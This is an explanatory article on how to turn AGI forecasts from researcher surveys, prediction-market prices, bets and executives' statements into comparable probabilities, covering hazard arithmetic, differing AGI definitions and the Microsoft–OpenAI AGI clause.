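# Reading AGI dates from public statements, prediction markets and bets

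## What AGI dates, prices and bets are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed stricter definition, so companies, survey designers and betting platforms each use their own. A timeline is a forecast of when such a system, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Company heads give timelines in interviews, and researchers give them in surveys. Traders bet money on what a laboratory will announce, and occasionally a named sceptic and a named believer bet against each other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review this material for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and staff then checked. They find that over five years expert timelines moved from around mid-century towards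 the near term, and that some leaders of AI laboratories now put AGI one to four years away.

An interview gives a year, a prediction market gives a price in cents, and a bet gives a pair of stakes. To compare them, a reader has to convert each into the probability that a stated event happens by a stated date.

### A single year and the distribution behind it

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite and newer forecasts have overtaken, gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median stands for a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance that it comes later or never, which the shorthand "experts expect it in 2047" leaves out. A forecaster could give that median while putting nearly all the probability between 2045 and 2050, or while spreading it from next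 year into the next century. These two forecasts imply different chances of HLMI by 2030, which matters to anyone making plans for that year.

What separates them is the probability distribution, the full account of how much chance each forecaster gives to each year. Three terms describe it:

- The *cumulative probability* for a date is the chance that the event has happened by then. It can only stay level or rise as the date moves later.
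- The *median date* is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%.
- The *yearly hazard* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. If it is h, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, so the cumulative probability is 1 − (1 − h)^n. With a hazard of 13% a year:

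| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 75.2% |

The numbers in the middle column fall although the hazard does not, because the event can happen in year five only if it did not happen in the first four. The single most likely year is the first, the median is the fifth, and the average wait is 1 divided by 0.13, or between seven and eight years. A forecaster who believed exactly this table could truthfully name any of the three in an interview, and people who name a year seldom explain which they mean.

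Real figures sometimes come close to a constant hazard. In April 2026 Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a crypto-wallet app, showed contracts on whether OpenAI would announce that it had attained AGI, at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These probabilities are cumulative, so the hazard for a period is the probability added during it divided by the probability that no announcement came earlier. For 2027 that is 11 points out of 85, or 13%. For 2028 and 2029 together it is 18 points out of 74, or 24%, which is again 13% a year.

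Two months later, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed a 64% chance that any company would announce AGI before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The same arithmetic gives a hazard of about 19% for 2029 but only 7% for 2030. Some fall makes sense, because if no company has announced AGI by 2030, it has probably turned out to be hard. A drop that steep within a year may also just mean that few people were trading the later contract.

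### The contract that pays one dollar

Those percentages come from prices. On an exchange such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts with two sides. A YES share pays one dollar if the event happens by the deadline and nothing if it does not, and a NO share does the reverse. Exactly one of the two will pay, so a pair is always worth a dollar, and Polymarket creates one pair for every dollar that comes in. The first price appears when two traders disagree. In Polymarket's example, one trader offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO. The offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them and each trader gets a share.

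The implied probability is the chance of a YES settlement read straight from the price, before any correction, so a YES share priced at 60 cents implies a 60% chance. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% values that share at 70 cents on average (0.7 times one dollar, plus 0.3 times nothing), so she expects to gain 10 cents by buying it at 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects the same gain from buying NO at 40 cents. Traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies have a reason to buy YES, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to buy NO, which pushes the YES price down. Kalshi describes the price as settling where these pressures balance.

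Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* goes further, arguing that if a market did consistently worse than the best available expert, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver, anyone could get rich by always betting on his opinion. So either the market is at least as good as he is over the long run, or people are passing up easy money. This is a good argument about elections, which recur. It is weaker for AGI, which will arrive at most once, so a trader who spots a wrong price cannot count on a long series of similar bets to prove the error and profit from it.

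Reading prices as probabilities still has respectable support. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service describes the price in a liquid market as "generally regarded" as the market's assessment of the odds. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) says academic studies have mostly found such prices well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of events priced at 70 cents happen, but it also lists some conspicuous misses. The study it singles out covers nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 US election. Unlike AGI contracts, elections have a fixed date and a winner whom nearly everyone recognises.

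Even in theory, a market price equals the true probability only under certain conditions. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, starts from a model in which the two are equal as long as the exchange charges no fees, and shows that a fee on winnings makes them differ. Fees are one reason to correct a price before using it. Another is that nobody can collect on a correct forecast of human extinction, as AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) points out.

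Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. With buyers at 34 cents and sellers at 40, the page shows 37%, even though no one is offering to trade at 37 cents. When the gap is wider than 10 cents, the page shows the price of the last trade instead, and that trade may be old on a contract that rarely trades.

### Where the numbers come from

Public statements are the easiest AGI dates to produce. A speaker names a year or a range without attaching a probability, and usually has no money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that an AI able to learn new knowledge as well as a person can was 5 to 20 years away, according to The Information. He could be nearly certain that it will arrive within that range, or he could consider the range only the most likely part of a much wider one. Some statements are declarations that AGI already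 exists, which are evidence of what the speaker is willing to claim rather than of the capability itself. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) presented such a claim by the head of the chip maker Nvidia alongside the price of a contract on an OpenAI announcement.

On real-money exchanges, participants buy and sell the one-dollar contracts, and their trades set a price for each deadline. Kalshi operates under the US derivatives regulator, while Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain. Both exchanges are very large, but AI is a small part of their trading. A former technology chief of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), estimates that sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. He counts only a few dozen AI markets across the two exchanges, with $25 million in volume, and most of them are about which laboratory will have the top model on a given date.

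Play-money markets work in nearly the same way, but without dollars. On Manifold, a new user receives 1,000 units of mana, a currency that nobody can exchange for cash. A correct share pays one unit, so the price again reads as a percentage. The Information reported that around the end of 2025, Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, which makes 2036 their median date. Manifold argues that traders who compete for reputation forecast well enough without real stakes. It is hard to establish whether they do as well as traders who bet real money. Asterisk's author tried to compare the two kinds of platform but found too few questions in common.

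Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that forecasters on the platform submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, without buying shares or staking anything. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a whole distribution, which readers have to guess from the other sources on the list. Metaculus then combines the submissions into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but they caution that the platform's test for AGI sets a lower bar than many definitions do.

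In a bet between named people, two parties agree on an event, a deadline and how much each will pay if they lose. The ratio of the stakes determines the probability at which both sides break even. If a believer bets $100 against a sceptic's $300 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, the believer breaks even at a 25% chance, as would the buyer of a 25-cent contract. If both are betting to make money, the believer thinks the chance is higher than 25% and the sceptic thinks it is lower, but we can't tell from the stakes how much higher or lower.

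Bond and share prices are the most indirect source. Investors buy bonds and shares for the return, usually without thinking about AGI, and their trades set interest rates and prices. Deriving a probability of AGI from these requires an economic model of how AGI would affect growth, saving and profits, and any error in the model carries over into the probability.

### The order of work

The same five steps make any source usable. The example here is the April 2026 contract on OpenAI, at 44% before 2030.

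1. *Fix the event.* The contract is about an announcement by OpenAI. OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, or build it and keep quiet, or see another company get there first. The choice of event moves the number a great deal: for the same deadline, the contract on any company stood at 71% in June.

2. *Convert the source into a probability.* A price of 44 cents gives 44% by the end of 2029, before corrections. To get a median date, a reader has to assume something about later years. If the hazard of 13% simply continues, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in the autumn of 2030.

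3. *Check how it will be settled.* Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide who wins. In this case they come down to verification from OpenAI, so the company under discussion supplies the deciding fact. On Manifold the person who wrote the question normally decides.

4. *Check the record.* For a public statement this means the speaker's earlier predictions, and for a price it means how often events at similar prices came about. Asterisk's author found that among markets open for 90 days or more, those with heavier trading were more accurate. That counts against relying much on a contract that runs for years and that few people trade.

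5. *Compare with measurements.* Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking, among other indicators, how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. If the price jumps after a chief executive's interview while measurements of that kind stay on their old trend, traders have probably learned something about what the company will announce and rather little about what its systems can do.

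## Fixing which event a date refers to

The choice of event can move an AGI date by decades, even within one survey of AI researchers. The AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023, which gave 2047 for HLMI, also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Those answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A newspaper could quote either year as the date by which researchers expect AGI.

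### Four events under one name

A forecaster who gives a year for AGI may have any of four events in mind: a system with the capability exists, the capability changes the economy, a company declares that it has AGI, or a judge rules that a written condition has come true. These events can happen years apart and in almost any order.

The capability will probably exist first inside the company that builds the system, and outsiders may not hear of it for months. Sarma and colleagues are unsure whether controlled tests could ever establish abilities this broad. Economic change usually takes longer, because firms have to start using a system before it can affect productivity or employment. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing took another two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since cloud services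 deliver software almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Some forecasters include the economic effect in their definition of the event. Holden Karnofsky, whose term "transformative AI" appears in several influential forecasting models, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A date for transformative AI therefore refers to when that change happens, and a company could have the necessary system for some time before then.

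A company can declare AGI without any change in capability if it sees some advantage in using the word. A ruling depends on the written condition and on the evidence available to the judge, who may be a market's operator, a panel of experts or the two parties to a bet. Metaculus settles its questions by its own detailed tests. A ruling can come years after the capability exists if the condition is strict, or when few people would agree that AGI had arrived if the condition is easy.

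### What would count as proof

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows that the company has kept this wording since at least March 2019. To prove that a system qualifies, someone would have to list the work people do for pay, weight each kind by its value, and show that the system does more than half of the total better than people, largely unsupervised. The definition does not specify which people to compare the system with, or whether physical work counts as well as desk work. A forecaster who includes physical work such as building and nursing also has to predict when robots will be able to do it.

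Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, accepted a much narrower test in March 2026: whether an AI could run a billion-dollar company. An AI could pass by running a single company with one popular app, even if it were useless in a hospital or a physics department. An observer would also want proof that the AI made the decisions, and agreement on whether the billion means revenue or market value and how long the company has to last.

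In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI by comparison with a person instead of the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take the abilities to test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human intelligence, and adapt psychological tests designed for people. The results across ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, add up to a score on which 100% means AGI. Sarma and colleagues give the published scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the 2025 score of 57% doesn't describe today's best systems.

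This is the most testable of the definitions, but the score still depends on choices such as how to average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the area of general knowledge into five parts, on which GPT-4 scored 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. The ordinary average is 80. A geometric average multiplies the five numbers and takes the fifth root, so one very weak part greatly lowers the result. GPT-4's geometric average is 6.3 (the calculation evidently replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, since a zero would make the result zero). GPT-5, which scored 50 on the weak part, has an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric average of 87.1. A trend line for this area would therefore show modest progress with the ordinary average but a leap with the geometric one.

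Another choice is whether AGI must act autonomously. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous action out of their definition and do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could therefore score 100% under their definition without being "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's charter requires.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework replaces the single threshold with a scale. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the framework separates depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). Sarma and colleagues say it also describes increasing degrees of autonomy. Evidence that a system had reached a given level would be its results on a wide range of tasks, compared with people's results. A date under this framework needs a level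 attached, because two speakers who both cite DeepMind could otherwise have systems of very different strength in mind.

The two AI Impacts definitions are the strictest on the list. HLMI requires that unaided machines be able to do *every* task except those for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Full automation of labour sets the same standard for every occupation. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so an economy full of human workers would not count against either definition, but a single task that machines couldn't do would. People can forecast HLMI, but nobody could certify that it had arrived, because nobody could test every task.

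Requiring AI to do every task, rather than most, can make a forecast date much later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans do for pay. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50, twice as long.

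The abbreviation HLMI has two meanings. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used it in an earlier survey for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a far lower bar than the AI Impacts definition. Their sample was also unusual, since 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach the typical-human wording to the AI Impacts result. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instructions rule out. Since even a careful review can make these mistakes, it is worth checking the original question when a news report gives only "experts" and a year.

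### How the AI Impacts surveys produce a date

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the previous year. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that enthusiasts were not overrepresented. Of the respondents, 1,714 answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about full automation of labour.

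Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these points to get that person's cumulative probability for every year. It then averaged the curves, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That year may differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

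The form of the question also affects the answer. Half the respondents estimated the years in which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the same definition of HLMI, the first group's answers reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the familiar date of 2047.

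The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is much larger, and the dates are in the wrong order. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labour should then come no later than HLMI, yet the survey's forecast for it was 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance are closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

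Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations but cannot choose among them. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question on occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing particular jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. Whatever the cause, a reader who quotes 2047 without 2116 is reporting a date that depends on how the question was worded.

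The surveys are more useful for following a trend, because AI Impacts has kept its definitions the same. A fourth round, published in September 2026, moved HLMI to 2042 and full automation of labour to 2098, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2016 survey had put HLMI at 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 within eight years. For the fourth round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

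The researchers gave these answers in December 2024, so the forecast was already 21 months old when it appeared. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. It is hard to say how this biases the date, because researchers at these companies see the newest systems first but also work for firms that benefit from high expectations.

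### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050

A more recent panel gave a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting other events). The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

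The institute defines AGI as a commercially sold system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote on the same page instead describes the event as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet one of these definitions years before the other.

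The year 2050 also comes with a condition. The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To remove the condition, a reader multiplies by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
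- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises evenly. This is approximate, because the 80% and the years are medians from separate questions and may come from different experts. Still, "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050" overstates the panel's forecast by about ten percentage points.

The panel was also forecasting its own ruling rather than the event itself. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier report presented forecasts of how panelists would vote as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, and the institute reworded it after criticism.

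HLMI is more demanding than the institute's definition in most respects, since it covers physical work, leaves out no tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A world with HLMI would very likely have a system that meets the institute's criteria, or would soon have one on sale, so the institute's event should come first. Yet the institute's date is eight years later than the 2042 of the latest AI Impacts survey, or about fifteen years later after removing the condition. Something other than strictness must explain this. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the AI Impacts survey includes only people who publish in AI venues. Panelists may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree. The institute also reports the median expert's answer, while AI Impacts reports an average of curves. Nobody has asked one group both questions, so the size of each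 effect is unknown.

Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 researchers in October 2026 about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. An online poll of this size is weak evidence about the profession, but it shows that published researchers can disagree about whether such a system already exists.

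### When a contract depended on the word

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison describes a clause in the partnership under which Microsoft's rights would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter's definition is too loose to decide when a licence ends. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is different from human-level ability. A system might earn that much from a few valuable uses, and a system as able as a well-educated adult might never do so if competitors sold something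 similar at a low price.

In October 2025 the companies separated the declaration from the ruling. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it, as OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, a statement that Microsoft (2025) also published. The statement did not give the definition that the panel would apply. Several things depended on the outcome:

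- Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure kept exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end its access. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed.

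Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, in a text Microsoft also published, that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could offer its products on any cloud. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI condition. That reading is hard to dispute for the payments, and AGI can no longer end the licence's exclusivity because the licence is already non-exclusive. The April text does not cover the confidential research methods, so it is unclear whether AGI still affects those rights.

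Before April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI if the panel upheld the declaration, and Microsoft had a reason to contest it. Afterwards, OpenAI could claim AGI with far less at stake. Its president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that GPT-6 Astra might open the age of AGI, according to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr, but by then the revenue share no longer depended on such a claim. Prediction market prices from before and after the change therefore concern OpenAI announcements with different consequences, even where the market contract's wording is identical.

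### Comparing two dates

The table gives the year in which each forecast reaches 50% probability, unless otherwise noted. For surveys that asked about a number of years, the date is the survey year plus that number.

| Event | Source | Forecast made | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 2060 |
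| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| HLMI | Portfolio | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour: every occupation | Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 2164 |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |
| Full automation of labour | Portfolio | December 2024 | 2098 |
| 90% of paid human tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2043 |
| 99% of paid human tasks | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2068 |
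| Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | Playtech | October 2026 | Within 3–5 years (middle respondent) |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Price on Solflare | April 2026 | 44% by the end of 2029; 50% by autumn 2030 if the yearly hazard from then on is 13% |

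Before subtracting one date from another, a reader can work through five checks:

1. *Write each event out in a sentence.* It should cover which tasks count, which people set the standard, what the system may cost and whether it has to act on its own. If a speaker has never supplied these details, the date is comparable at most with the same speaker's earlier ones.

2. *Sort the events into capability, economic effect, declaration and ruling.* If they fall into different groups, the comparison needs an explicit estimate of the delay between them. The OpenAI price and the HLMI dates fail here, because a company can announce AGI decades before machines can do every task.

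3. *Ask whether one event implies the other.* Anything that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90%, so the second date must not be later than the first. Where two dates break such a rule, as HLMI and full automation of labour do, the wording or the choice of respondents is affecting the answers.

4. *Put the probabilities on the same footing.* The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 has to become roughly 2057 before it can stand beside a date that carries no such condition.

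5. *Compare when and how the forecasters answered.* The HLMI dates for 2023 and 2024 pass every check, since AI Impacts put the same question to similar groups about fourteen months apart, and the move from 2047 to 2042 is therefore good evidence that opinion shifted. A five-year difference between two unrelated surveys would be much weaker evidence, given that the form of the question alone moved the 2023 answer by seventeen.

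## Turning a public statement into a probability

The AI Impacts surveys attach a probability to every date, but interviewers seldom ask for one. The head of an AI company can therefore name a year without saying how likely it is, and listeners have to guess from words such as "could", "likely" and "by".

### What people hear in "could" and "likely"

Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found in 1951 that such guesses can differ widely. His office had told the US government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

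In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed that "probable" and its synonym "likely" should mean 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take 6. He assigned no number to "possible", "could" or "might", since they fit any event that is neither certain nor ruled out.

Later experiments found the same spread among ordinary readers. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked some 1,700 people to put numbers on common phrases for *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), and most answers for "a real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. Readers can misjudge such phrases even when an official scale defines them. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's statements in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements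 around the world* (2014) and found that lay readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

Listeners tend to take "can" and "could" to mean a higher probability than the speaker has in mind. Teigen and Filkuková report in *Can > Will* (2013) that people say "can" about outcomes at the extreme end of what they think might happen, but listeners believe those outcomes are fairly probable.

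"As early as 2027" describes the early end of a forecast and doesn't tell the reader the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast put the probability of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A headline saying that researchers think HLMI could come as early as 2027 would have been accurate, but anyone who took 2027 for the median would have been twenty years too early. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, a warning that later retellings tend to omit.

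### From a quotation to a range

1. *Find the full quotation and its date.* In May 2026, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported both that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI could arrive in four years and that he broadly expected it around 2030. The year is the same, but the first sentence on its own would pass for a remote possibility. The date of the interview matters because "within two years", said in January 2026, means January 2028 no matter when someone repeats it.

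2. *Record the speaker's definition.* Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot do, as Fortune (2025) reported. "Very surprised" suggests 90% or more. But the event is loose, since chess programs have long done something people cannot, so the figure can't be carried over to AGI.

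3. *Classify the claim.* The date may be one by which AGI is possible, one by which it is likely, a median, or a company's target. Or the speaker may claim that AGI is already here.

4. *Assign a range.* A single number would hide the disagreement that Kent found among his own colleagues.

5. *Choose a distribution.* One date with one probability fixes a single point, and any other year depends on the shape of the curve that the reader draws through it.

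6. *Adjust for incentives and selection.* The first five steps estimate what the speaker believes, or at least claims to believe. What a reader should believe is a separate matter and needs its own number.

These are reasonable starting ranges for the fourth step:

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | Chance by the date named |
|---|---|---|
| Possible by | "could", "as early as", "as soon as" | 5–30% |
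| Likely by | "likely", "probably" | 60–90% |
| Median | "50% by", "I expect it around" | 40–60% |
| Target | "we aim to have it by" | Depends on how often the company meets its targets |
| Already here | "we're there" | Above 50% on the speaker's own definition, no figure for any other |

The ranges are judgement calls. The range for "likely" is slightly wider than Kent's because executives have not agreed to use his scale. The range for "could" assumes that speakers seldom mention a date they consider less than 5% likely, and that most would choose a stronger word for one above 30%.

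### Hassabis: 50% by 2030

Hassabis's view is easier to convert than most executives' because he has given a probability. In July 2025, he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50% (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He set a high standard for AGI, requiring a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His claim is a median, so the fourth step is already done, but we still need to work out what probability he gave to earlier years such as 2027.

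Suppose "by 2030" means the middle of 2030, five years after the interview. With a constant hazard, the chance that AGI has not arrived halves every five years, so after t years it is 0.5^(t/5). The end of 2027 is two and a half years after the interview, so the chance that AGI arrives by then is 1 − 0.5^0.5, or 29%.

A peaked distribution gives a much lower figure. In the simplest one, a triangle, the chance per month rises steadily from zero in mid-2025 to a maximum in mid-2030, then falls steadily back to zero in mid-2035. Half the area lies on each side of the peak, so the median is still mid-2030. For the first five years, the cumulative probability after t years is 0.5 × (t/5)², which is 12.5% at two and a half years.

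| By | Constant hazard | Triangle with its peak in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| End of 2027 | 29.3% | 12.5% |
| Mid-2030 | 50% | 50% |
| End of 2032 | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| End of 2034 | 73.2% | 99.5% |

The same sentence therefore supports either 12.5% or 29% for 2027. The vagueness of "by 2030" matters less, because moving the 50% point to the start or end of that year changes either figure by less than three percentage points.

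Hassabis' other remarks favour the peak. Under a constant hazard, the most likely single year is always the next one, which is a strange belief for someone who keeps saying "around 2030". In May 2026 he told Axios that he now saw 2029 as a possibility, and people don't usually say that about a year if they already thought every earlier year at least as likely. However, the triangle is surely too confident in ruling out late dates, since it leaves no chance after mid-2035. About a month before the podcast, he had given a range of five to ten years, according to Fortune (2025). The midpoint of that range is two or three years later than the median he gave Fridman.

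A fair reading of his July 2025 view is a 10–30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, with the lower half of that range more plausible. If AGI by his standard has not arrived by October 2026, the probability assigned to earlier dates no longer counts, and the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 falls to 16% under the constant hazard and 10% under the triangle.

### Amodei: one to two years, or one to three

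Amodei's statements need more interpretation because he uses the term "powerful AI", which he also describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre. That is stricter than most definitions of AGI, so if he is right about the date, a system that meets a looser definition should exist by then too.

Anthropic predicted that AI with Nobel-level intellect, able to use a computer as people do, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, according to a summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such systems could appear in as little as one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave estimates of one to three years and 90% within a decade, according to a reader's summary, *Dario Amodei — We Are Near the End of the Exponential*.

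Amodei's 90% within ten years is the most useful number here because it has a date attached. If the hazard is constant, the chance that powerful AI has not arrived after t years is 0.1 raised to the power t/10, which is almost exactly one half after three years. His ten-year figure therefore implies a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and about 50% by February 2029, without using the phrase "one to three years".

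The other statements give limits on either side. If the middle of Amodei's "one to three years" is his median, the 50% point falls in February 2028, so the chance by the end of 2027 is a little under 50%. A cautious reader could instead give the whole window only a 50% probability, spread evenly. About 44% of the window falls before the end of 2027, which gives 22%. The January essay alone, with its "as soon as", would allow a figure as low as 5%. But a month later Amodei gave a window only one year longer without those words, so he was describing more than a remote possibility.

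That gives a probability of 20–50% by the end of 2027, with a central estimate of 35%. Anyone who reads the earlier "late 2026 or early 2027" as a median would put it above 50%. The later statements deserve more weight, since they allow more time.

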